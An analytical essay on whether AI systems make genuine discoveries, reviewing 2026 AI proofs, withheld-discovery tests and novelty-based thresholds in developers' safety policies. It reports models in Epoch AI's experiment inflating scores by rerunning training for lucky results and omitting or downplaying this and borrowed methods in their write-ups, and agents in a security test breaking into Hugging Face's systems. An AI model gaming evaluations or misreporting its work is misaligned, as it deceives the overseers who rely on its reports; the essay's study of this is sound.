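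*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave two models that had not seen the SDPO paper a strong existing method to beat. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, the part of the method that mattered achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

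Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Neither gave much credit to the earlier work that its notes showed it had used. The models therefore made the kind of novelty claim that Gupta and Pruthi's experts had learned to distrust. Only a careful reader of the notes would have caught the problem.

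GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its experiment, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its report, but it had searched the provided code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

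This makes the failures of Sol and Fable 5 harder to interpret. If a model can't match a method even when it knows how the method works, at least part of its problem is carrying out ideas, and we can't tell from its score whether it could have thought of the method. The same problem would arise in a full Einstein Test, where a system might think of the right theory but make an algebra mistake.

It is also debatable whether SDPO counts as a discovery. Researchers had long trained models on the outputs of other models, and people used error messages as feedback long before language models existed. A skeptic who calls the 2026 proofs recombination would presumably say the same about SDPO. In that case, the test showed two models failing to recombine known ideas, whereas skeptics accuse models of only recombining them.

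This kind of test also stops working once new models have trained on the discovery. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026 and was in the training data of new models within months. Experimenters can delay this problem by using unpublished research. In the summer of 2026, one group gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

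*AInstein* (2025), by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, applies the same idea to smaller discoveries. An early version turned landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical vocabulary, but a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it. The full study used 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A model rewrote each paper's summary as a problem without its solution, and other models then proposed, criticised and revised solutions.

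The best models produced a solution that an AI judge accepted as feasible and complete for more than 70% of the problems. They matched the published method at most 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers.

The conclusion is too strong. A low match rate shows that the models were mostly not recalling the published paper, but they could still have been recalling another known method that fits the problem. In one of the study's examples, the language models proposed standard statistical techniques for a problem about neural networks, while the published solution borrowed from models of how brain cells fire. Nobody built any of the proposed solutions, and the Stanford experiments found that AI ideas compare less well with human ideas after people carry them out.

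Mishra and colleagues also had 20 experts compare AI proposals with published solutions to newer problems, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, the experts judged the AI proposal more original in 65.2% of comparisons and better at solving the problem in 73.5%. However, the experts often disagreed, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

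Two of the models independently rediscovered how to store tree-like data in a curved space, which extends a familiar method. But they missed a way to speed up AI agents that came from processor design, where a chip starts work on an instruction before it is clear whether the result will be needed. Instead, they suggested saving earlier results and running the code faster. Mishra and colleagues think that models reliably extend familiar methods but fail to carry ideas between distant fields. If so, the weakness is in Boden's combinational creativity, the kind that skeptics now tend to grant to AI. The evidence is thin, though. It relies heavily on a few examples, and the models were trained on nothing later than 2024.

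### Which requirements the tests meet

The table shows how the four main tests do on the first three requirements for a novelty criterion.

| Test | Discoveries on both sides | Same verdict under any accurate description | Judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein Test | Unknown, since no capable system has taken it | Yes, if judges can prove that two theories are equivalent | Probably, in physics |
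| ARIA's worlds | Yes, since models find some rules and miss others | Partly, because the count depends on how designers divide a law into rules | Yes so far, between AI graders |
| Epoch AI's test | Can't tell, as it hides only one discovery | Yes, because it measures the gain | Mostly, but someone must decide which gains count |
| AInstein | Yes, since models match some papers and miss others | No, because a match depends on how closely methods must agree | Weakly |

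These experiments all distinguish discoveries that a particular system reached from those it didn't, given a stated knowledge base, budget and amount of help. This is different from distinguishing recombination from genuine discovery. It is closer to the patent-law question of what a skilled person would have done, with the model in place of the skilled person, and the distinction changes whenever the model improves.

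The fourth requirement was that people could apply the criterion before they know where an idea will lead. These tests can't judge a new idea, because they need a discovery that somebody has already made and checked. But experimenters can run them on a new model before it has discovered anything, which is often when they most need the information.

The fifth was that the line should track harm, and most of these tests weren't designed for that. Neither finding out why a red ball drifts north nor deriving general relativity would endanger anyone. Epoch AI's test comes closest. Owen and Bye chose a task from AI research because many people, including the leading AI companies, consider AI that can improve itself extremely dangerous.

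## AI results of 2025 and 2026 and the disputes over their originality

Withheld-discovery tests require questions whose answers are already known. In 2026, AI systems also answered famous open questions, so they can't simply have read the solutions. How original each answer was depends on what people knew beforehand, what the AI added, and what people contributed along the way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

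The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it roughly as follows. Suppose each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the real number of primes up to *n* differs from the number this would predict by not much more than √*n*. Up to a million, the prediction is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √*n* is 1,000. Formally, the hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only on one vertical line, apart from some trivial exceptions. A zero off the line would make the primes more irregular.

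Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the predicted count of primes is right in the long run, but not how large the error could get. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such results. In October 2026 an AI proof from OpenAI showed that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie at most 3/8 from the critical line.

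Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It uses a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity *m* at every solution, as (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros counted with multiplicity, so there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so it was unclear how to use the method on ordinary primes.

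*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and steered the work to the matching situation in the full problem. This led him and Claude to use theta lifts, which turn a function with many symmetries into another such function on a different space. Each lift in a chain would stand in for one extra multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for the primes up to *X*, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

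*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the rest of the argument. The chains of lifts help to show that certain running totals, which measure how far the primes stray from their expected density, stay below about the square root of *x*. This holds for every *x* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for values of *Y* as large as we like. A zero to the right of the line would push a total above that limit, so there are none there, and because zeros come in mirror-image pairs, there are none to the left either.

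Experts describe this proof as combining existing mathematics with new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas could lead to.

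These remarks are compatible. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, but using a thousand lifts in place of a derivative may still be new, much as Whittle's jet engine put a known turbine to a new purpose. Marcus said he had heard of no new techniques, but he said so two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone had had time to look. His point about human help is stronger. He notes that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of machine-readable mathematics that people had built over years.

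### What has to wait until people understand the proof

Alpöge released the proof only as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that two independent checking programs accepted them. The proof is correct, but few people can say how it works. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

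Line counts are a poor guide to the proof's novelty, because they mostly measure how wordy the first version was. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds its tools, many of them established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. That 6.6% is about 1.15 million of the original 17.4 million lines. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the entire proof in about 76,000 lines, roughly one-fifteenth the length of the original final argument alone. A new idea could also as easily be in the tools as in the final argument.

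The readable accounts so far don't prove the part that matters most for originality. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a single inequality about primes, but reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. Both let readers follow the step from the bound to the hypothesis, which uses fairly classical methods. The full proof of the bound, which uses the chains of lifts, so far exists only as code.

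Until people understand that part, they can't judge whether the chain of lifts will help solve other problems or whether a better proof will avoid it. They also can't rule out that some of its steps already appear in the literature under another name.

Earlier, in October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a particularly disruptive kind of possible exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Mathematicians posted ever simpler versions within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages while trying to use more elementary, classical tools. If the Riemann proof is simplified in the same way, later versions may not depend on 50 years of number theory as the first does. Alpöge expects huge simplifications. McBurnett also quotes Tao, who distinguishes a result's "right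 proof" from its first one.

Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof gives people little insight. They point out that readers learn from the proofs people write, even though those proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The usual approach replaces space and time with a grid of points, where everything is well defined, and shrinks the gaps between the points to zero. The hard part is proving that the theory's predictions approach definite, finite values as the gaps shrink.

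Much of this work existed already. In a series of papers in the 1980s, the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Bałaban controlled the grid theory by repeatedly averaging over small blocks of points. In 2000 Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a million-dollar award. They said there was ample indication that known methods could be extended to construct the theory in a finite four-dimensional space, and that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

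On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists, which is half of the Millennium Prize problem on the theory. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), a committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and the Nobel laureate David Gross, accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

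This criticism concerns the knowledge base. A paper that leaves out its sources makes its own contribution look larger, as with the copied research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined. The missing citations don't mean the result was already known. If it had been, the problem would not still have been open in October. The AI contributed the step from the earlier estimates to a finished construction, and poor citations make the size of that step hard for anyone but a specialist to judge.

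Jaffe and Witten's description is also a problem for skeptics who deny that a result is a discovery because it used known methods. Jaffe and Witten expected known methods to work, and still thought the result would be a breakthrough, a quarter of a century before anyone achieved it. In patent law, the expectation of success would count towards obviousness, but decades of failure to achieve the result would count against it.

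### Spanning trees, circuits and codes

Suppose a company has a list of possible cable links between towns, with the cost of each, and must choose links that connect every town at the lowest total cost. Such a network is called a minimum spanning tree. The open question was whether a method that compares costs and makes no random choices could always find one in time proportional to the length of the list.

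Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best method known was already very close to the goal. It was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it would never exceed 4 for any list that could exist in practice. A randomized method had already reached the goal. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the question. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song answered it with a new algorithm, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

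In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that no method based on comparing costs could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. The new result implies that their algorithm also runs in time proportional to the length of the list. An algorithm with the desired speed had therefore been in print for 24 years without anyone knowing it was that fast. The new discovery was that this speed is possible, and a definition of novelty limited to new algorithms would have excluded it.

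The authors' statement establishes who had the main ideas more clearly than in any other case here. It doesn't establish whether those ideas combine known techniques, but other researchers can check that by reading the paper, without waiting years as they may have to for the Riemann proof.

On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture by Leslie Valiant, open since the 1970s. It says that the permanent, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs, takes vastly more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant. Aaronson thought the two proofs looked similar. Both use a sophisticated kind of compression and finish with diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 and Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that mathematicians had developed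 for this purpose.

The two proofs resemble Darwin's and Wallace's independent discoveries of natural selection, and suggest that the best systems were able to prove the conjecture by November 2026. They are weaker evidence than two human discoveries would be, because both companies train their models on much the same text. The companies also may not have found their proofs on the same day, since OpenAI released its proof a few hours after Anthropic's and could already have had it ready.

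The clearest testimony that an AI system made a new building block concerns the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October. The conjecture says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs of this sort often use a code, a way of writing a message with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal any tampering. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for most of her career, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages that Aaronson published the day after the release. The code is neither of the two standard kinds, and its construction is recursive.

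Her verdict was quick, and she found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. She suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist. If someone finds one, the strange code will be unnecessary, but it will still have been new. Her remark covers only one of the more than 370 proofs OpenAI released that week, so it is weak evidence of how often AI systems produce something new, though it does count against the view that they never do.

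### Gene transfer between bacteria

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result came from José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London. Some stretches of DNA in bacteria build their own protein shells but lack the tails that viruses use to attach to bacteria and inject DNA. The laboratory had found identical stretches in different species and wanted to know how they spread.

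After years of work, the team had concluded, but not yet published, that the shells leave the cell and pick up tails from viruses that infect other species, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Penadés gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Within two days it produced several hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer.

Most parts of the unpublished answer were already in print. *New Scientist* reported that March that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the same team described how these elements steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only inside a cell that the virus had also infected. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had already been published separately, and said that the system had put them together.

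The co-scientist's answer is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and the researchers best placed to combine these ideas had taken years to do so. *New Scientist* suggested that the AI may have succeeded by overlooking the supposed restriction that held the team back. Dropping a false assumption can be valuable, as it was when Einstein stopped assuming that space is flat. But a system that overlooked restrictions indiscriminately would usually be wrong, and one success can't show whether the co-scientist had a reason to drop this restriction. The wording of the question also helped, because it directed the system to a puzzle that had a solution.

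Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that human researchers no longer necessarily provide the main knowledge and creative contributions to a discovery. The spanning-tree algorithm fits this description better than the gene-transfer hypothesis, because Penadés's team supplied the question and a key paper for the hypothesis and did the experiments that showed it was true.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

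The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that tracks them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

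The model's search was useful, since forgotten papers can be hard to find. The mistake was to assume that solutions unknown to Bloom were unknown to everyone. In Boden's terms, the solutions were psychologically new to Bloom but not historically new.

This mistake is nearly impossible with the Riemann hypothesis, because thousands of experts would know if someone had solved it. It is much easier with obscure problems, where perhaps a few people have read the relevant papers. A model may also reproduce a forgotten proof from its training data without citing it, which is harder to detect than when it links to the paper. But De Toffoli and Duede note that in May 2026 AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, so the episode doesn't show that AI can only find old solutions.

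### Subtracting what AI can do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes assessing papers as human contributions. He would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or organising a theory.

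Guo would apply the same subtraction to every paper, because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether the author used AI. He lists what the tools do well, including building counterexamples, checking medium-length deductions, finding methods in distant fields and trying many proof strategies in parallel. He compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries a mathematician far but does not choose the destination.

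Guo's standard changes whenever the tools improve. In August 2026, when Guo wrote, no standard tool could have produced a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, so a number theorist who submitted one would have received nearly full credit for a problem that others had worked on for decades. By November, mathematicians were getting short proofs from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and an assessor applying Guo's rule would have given the same paper much less credit. Ben Green of Oxford, who got an elegant version through conversations with Astra, in effect applied the rule to himself when he wrote that "no human originality is claimed".

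Guo lists creating concepts as a human strength, but six weeks after his essay, Moshkovitz reported that OpenAI's proof had introduced a new code.

Assessors could fix the date, as patent law does, and subtract only what the standard tools could do when the author submitted the paper. They would have to test this with models that hadn't read the paper, because newer models could recall the proof.

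Fixing the date leaves other problems. Tao says that Alpöge used an internal AI model that other mathematicians didn't have. Guo's rule subtracts only what *standard* tools can reproduce, so Alpöge would get credit for whatever the internal model contributed, including the chain length that he attributes to Claude. Guo asks authors to disclose what their tools did, which would help, but then the assessment depends on honest disclosure after all.

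The effect of removing one part of a paper also depends on which other parts remain. Suppose a paper restates a problem in a new way and then proves the restated version. An AI system may fail every time when given the original problem, yet find the proof nine times out of ten when given the restatement. Whether AI can "reproduce" the proof then depends on how much of the paper it is allowed to see first. Uzunoglu and colleagues found the same effect when giving their model half an explanation doubled its success at finding new materials.

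Guo's rule measures what a person added. It isn't a test of novelty, and he doesn't present it as one. An AI proof full of ideas nobody had had before would score zero, and so would a routine calculation.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw a different line. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where people can check an answer reliably, and on open-ended ones, where they can't. People with very different views of AI say similar things. Marcus attributes much of the success in mathematics to formal checking, which is difficult elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can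 definitely test". (He had long treated the hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerous AI.)

The table applies the distinction to the cases above and to Epoch AI's test from the previous section.

| Task | How people can check it | How AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | A computer checks every step | Succeeded, with months of human guidance |
| Explain that proof to people | Readers judge whether they understand it | Incomplete after two weeks |
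| Show that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | A computer and five experts | Succeeded |
| Credit the earlier Yang–Mills work | Experts compare it with the literature | Fell short |
| Find a faster spanning-tree algorithm | Experts check a written proof | Succeeded |
| Guess how the bacterial DNA spreads | Years of laboratory work | Its first choice was right |
| Invent a training method | A measured score | 15% of the human method's gain, at similar training times |

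Most rows fit, with AI doing best where a proof could be checked line by line and worst at explaining and giving credit. Two rows fit less well. The system did well on the gene-transfer question even though it was open-ended, but this is a single case and the system had most of the pieces. Epoch AI's task had a measurable score, but the models fell far short.

Epoch AI's result suggests that the compute a check takes and its reliability matter more than whether a check exists. Lean gives an exact verdict on every small step, often within seconds. To check a training method, a model had to run a compute-heavy experiment with a noisy result, and both models exploited the noise by repeating runs until one looked good. Guo similarly says that AI tools work best with an explicit local objective, which lets them test each candidate and reject the ones that fail.

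Tasks with verifiable results can still include open-ended steps that require judgement, and checking the result shows whether that judgement was good. For example, no program could have confirmed that √*X* was the right length for the chain of lifts until much of the surrounding argument existed. Claude proposed it anyway, presumably by analogy, and the finished proof showed that it worked.

Part of the gap may also come from how long we take to recognise success. We can see the value of a Lean proof within days, but we may need decades to see the value of a good question. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 but set aside the search for a proof because his immediate purpose didn't require it. If an AI system proposed an equally fruitful conjecture today, we probably wouldn't recognise its value for years, and until then we would count it as another open-ended task at which AI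 had achieved little.

Even if there is a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, it does not match the distinction between recombination and discovery. The Unique Games proof was a verifiable task, and an expert who had spent her career on the problem thought it contained a new kind of code. The scientist who posed the open-ended question answered by the gene-transfer hypothesis said the pieces had already been published.

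## Whether a novelty criterion can serve as a safety test

Skepticism about AI creativity can sound like reassurance about AI safety. The reasoning is:

1. Some dangers, such as an attack that no defence anticipates, require a genuine discovery.
2. Current AI only recombines what people already know.
3. Therefore current AI does not pose those dangers.

The conclusion follows if "genuine discovery" keeps one meaning throughout, but neither of two possible meanings makes both premises convincing. If it means a change in the rules of a field, the claim that AI only recombines known ideas is at its most plausible. But the claim that only genuine discoveries are dangerous is then weak, because an attack made of familiar techniques can still beat a defender who has never seen them together. If it means any useful combination nobody had found before, the claim about danger is stronger, but AI has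 already made such discoveries, including the spanning-tree algorithm.

Unless "recombination" has a fixed meaning, no evidence can refute the claim that AI only recombines known ideas. Moshkovitz called the code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture completely new, but a skeptic can answer that codes and recursion are both old. If a proof used a concept with no such ancestry, the skeptic could call it a consequence of axioms that mathematicians already accepted. If that seemed strained, the skeptic could point out that a person wrote the prompt. Each reply may be fair by itself, but together they cover every possible result. A skeptic who uses them all will conclude "only recombination" whether or not AI can make discoveries, so that conclusion is not evidence either way. A safety team that relied on it would be as reassured by a very dangerous model as by a harmless one.

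### What developers mean by "novel"

AI developers use the word "novel" in the policies that set their capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector", meaning a route to such harm with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

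OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. It would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI therefore doesn't treat discovery as a requirement for severe danger. A model can be rated High for making known weapons available to more people. It can be rated Critical without producing anything new if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making an already regulated biological threat without human help. In cybersecurity, a model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise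 and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first applied its Critical cybersecurity threshold in 2026, and the published evidence did not depend on the word "novel". On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a standard benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the benchmark was contaminated. It built another from 20 serious flaws first made public between June and August, which is a small withheld-discovery test. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating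 system and turned them into working attacks.

"Previously unknown" is a better test than "novel" because it depends only on whether the people who maintain the software knew about a flaw. A skeptic could still call all of Astra's attacks recombinations, since finding flaws and chaining them together is an established craft. The skeptic might well be right, but the rating would have been the same. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

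These definitions may change. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also separates "non-novel" from "novel" chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the novel threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from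 top programmes, and the specialists number in the hundreds. The policy defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

Despite its label, this threshold depends on who could have made the weapon without the model, not on whether the design recombines known ideas. Because its date is fixed, it also doesn't change whenever the tools improve, as Guo's rule for crediting mathematicians does. Anthropic still revised the wording of the novel-weapons threshold in May to more closely track the threat it was worried about, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

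OpenAI uses a similar definition to choose which areas to track. It calls an outcome "net new" if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce it at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of actor. An old kind of attack can therefore be net new if it becomes cheap enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only threats that pass all of OpenAI's tests at once, including this one. His objection seems stronger against the requirement that a danger be measurable, because "net new" covers almost any danger that AI makes substantially worse.

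### Thresholds based on speed

For AI that speeds up AI research, both companies set thresholds that don't mention novelty. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its normal rate and automated research is plausibly a major reason. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective computing power, a year at double the rate brings two years' progress, which is a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement.

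In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

Nobody had to decide whether Claude's research ideas were original. Progress can double through many routine improvements, even if a skeptic could correctly call each one a recombination. A safety team that used novelty as its test might therefore have been falsely reassured a month earlier, when Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5 could not improve on an existing training method.

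Speed thresholds have problems too. Someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the difference is due to automation. Readers of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy could not tell whether "doubling" applied to progress or to researchers' productivity, which are quite different, until Anthropic clarified it in April. In February, Anthropic had said that an older threshold for automated research was becoming hard to rule out and the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

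OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. Its example is a new generation of models in four weeks. If that pace had to last three months, about three generations would appear before the threshold was clearly met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The leading indicator is harder to apply because people judge research scientists partly by the originality of their discoveries.

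### Four candidate criteria

The proposals of skeptics and their critics mostly reduce to four rules. A result is novel if:

- it doesn't follow from the knowledge base (derivability);
- it changes the conceptual space of its field (rule change);
- it surprises experts (surprise);
- a stated reference class could not have reached it within a stated budget (reach).

The table scores them on the five requirements for a usable line between recombination and discovery.

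| Criterion | Discoveries on both sides | Same verdict under any accurate description | Judges agree | Usable early | Tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivability | No, since no theorem qualifies and most measurements do | Yes, given a fixed knowledge base | In mathematics, but rarely elsewhere | Only if someone finds a derivation | No |
| Rule change | Only if trivial changes don't count | No | No | Rarely | No |
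| Surprise | Yes | No, since added detail makes any result less likely | Weakly | Yes, if someone thought to ask for a forecast | Weakly |
| Reach | Yes | Yes, if the test is whether something works | Yes, once they fix the class and budget | Yes, but slowly and at great cost | Only if testers choose a harmful task |

Derivability also can't always be checked, even in mathematics, where the concept is clearest. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a statement follows from a set of axioms. A proof shows that a result is derivable, but if nobody has found a proof, the result may be underivable or just hard to derive.

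In cybersecurity, whether an attack changes the rules depends on how the rules are described. Software designers assume that users can't do certain things, such as read each other's files, and an attack succeeds by breaking one of these assumptions. Every successful attack therefore changes the rules as the designer sees them, but it is ordinary exploration to the attacker, whose normal work is looking for assumptions to break.

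Surprise is easier to measure, since forecasters can give a probability in advance, but that probability changes with the news. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the price in a prediction market for someone settling this question before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, though he thinks this was an overreaction. The same proof in 2027 would be a great surprise by the earlier price, but about as surprising as a coin landing heads by the later one.

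Experts also quickly stop being surprised by an answer once they have seen it. Alpöge thought Claude's suggested length for the chain of lifts would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added in the next sentence, "And yet, what else could it be?"

The reach criterion does best of the four and is the only one whose downside we can calculate. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold already has this form.

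### What a reach test would cost

Suppose an AI system completes a difficult task, and testers want to know whether experts could have done it with the tools of 2023. They recruit ten teams and give each a year and $2 million, the least that Anthropic's "millions of dollars" could mean, and all ten teams fail.

If each team independently had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all ten would fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.26. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that a team's chance of success is below about 26%. This does not show that the task is out of reach, because if five hostile groups each independently had a 26% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78%.

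More teams would lower the limit, but slowly:

| Teams, all of which fail | 95% upper bound on a team's chance | Cost at $2 million a team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $20 million |
| 59 | 5% | $118 million |
| 299 | 1% | $598 million |

The supply of experts is a constraint, as well as money. If the reference class were the world's leading specialists, 59 teams of five would need 295 of them, which might be all there are.

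Testers would also have to show that the model did better than the teams. Suppose the model succeeds in one of ten runs and all ten human teams fail. If the model and the teams were equally capable, that success would be as likely to come from a team as from the model. The model would need four successes in ten runs before luck became an unlikely explanation. If four successes were scattered at random among the 20 attempts, the chance that all of them would be the model's is about 4%. Running the model 100 times would not help much, because with only ten human teams for comparison, it would need 28 successes.

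The calculation assumes that the teams fail independently, but experts who trained in the same departments tend to miss the same things. It also assumes that the test is safe to run. No one should pay 59 teams to try to design a pandemic virus, so testers would have to use a harmless substitute and hope that it is about as hard to design.

A year is also too long to wait for a reach test. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Nobody could have finished a reach test in that time, so it mattered where OpenAI placed the burden of proof. It treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to tighten its security and pause any Astra work that didn't meet the new standard. A policy that required proof of novelty first would have delayed those safeguards.

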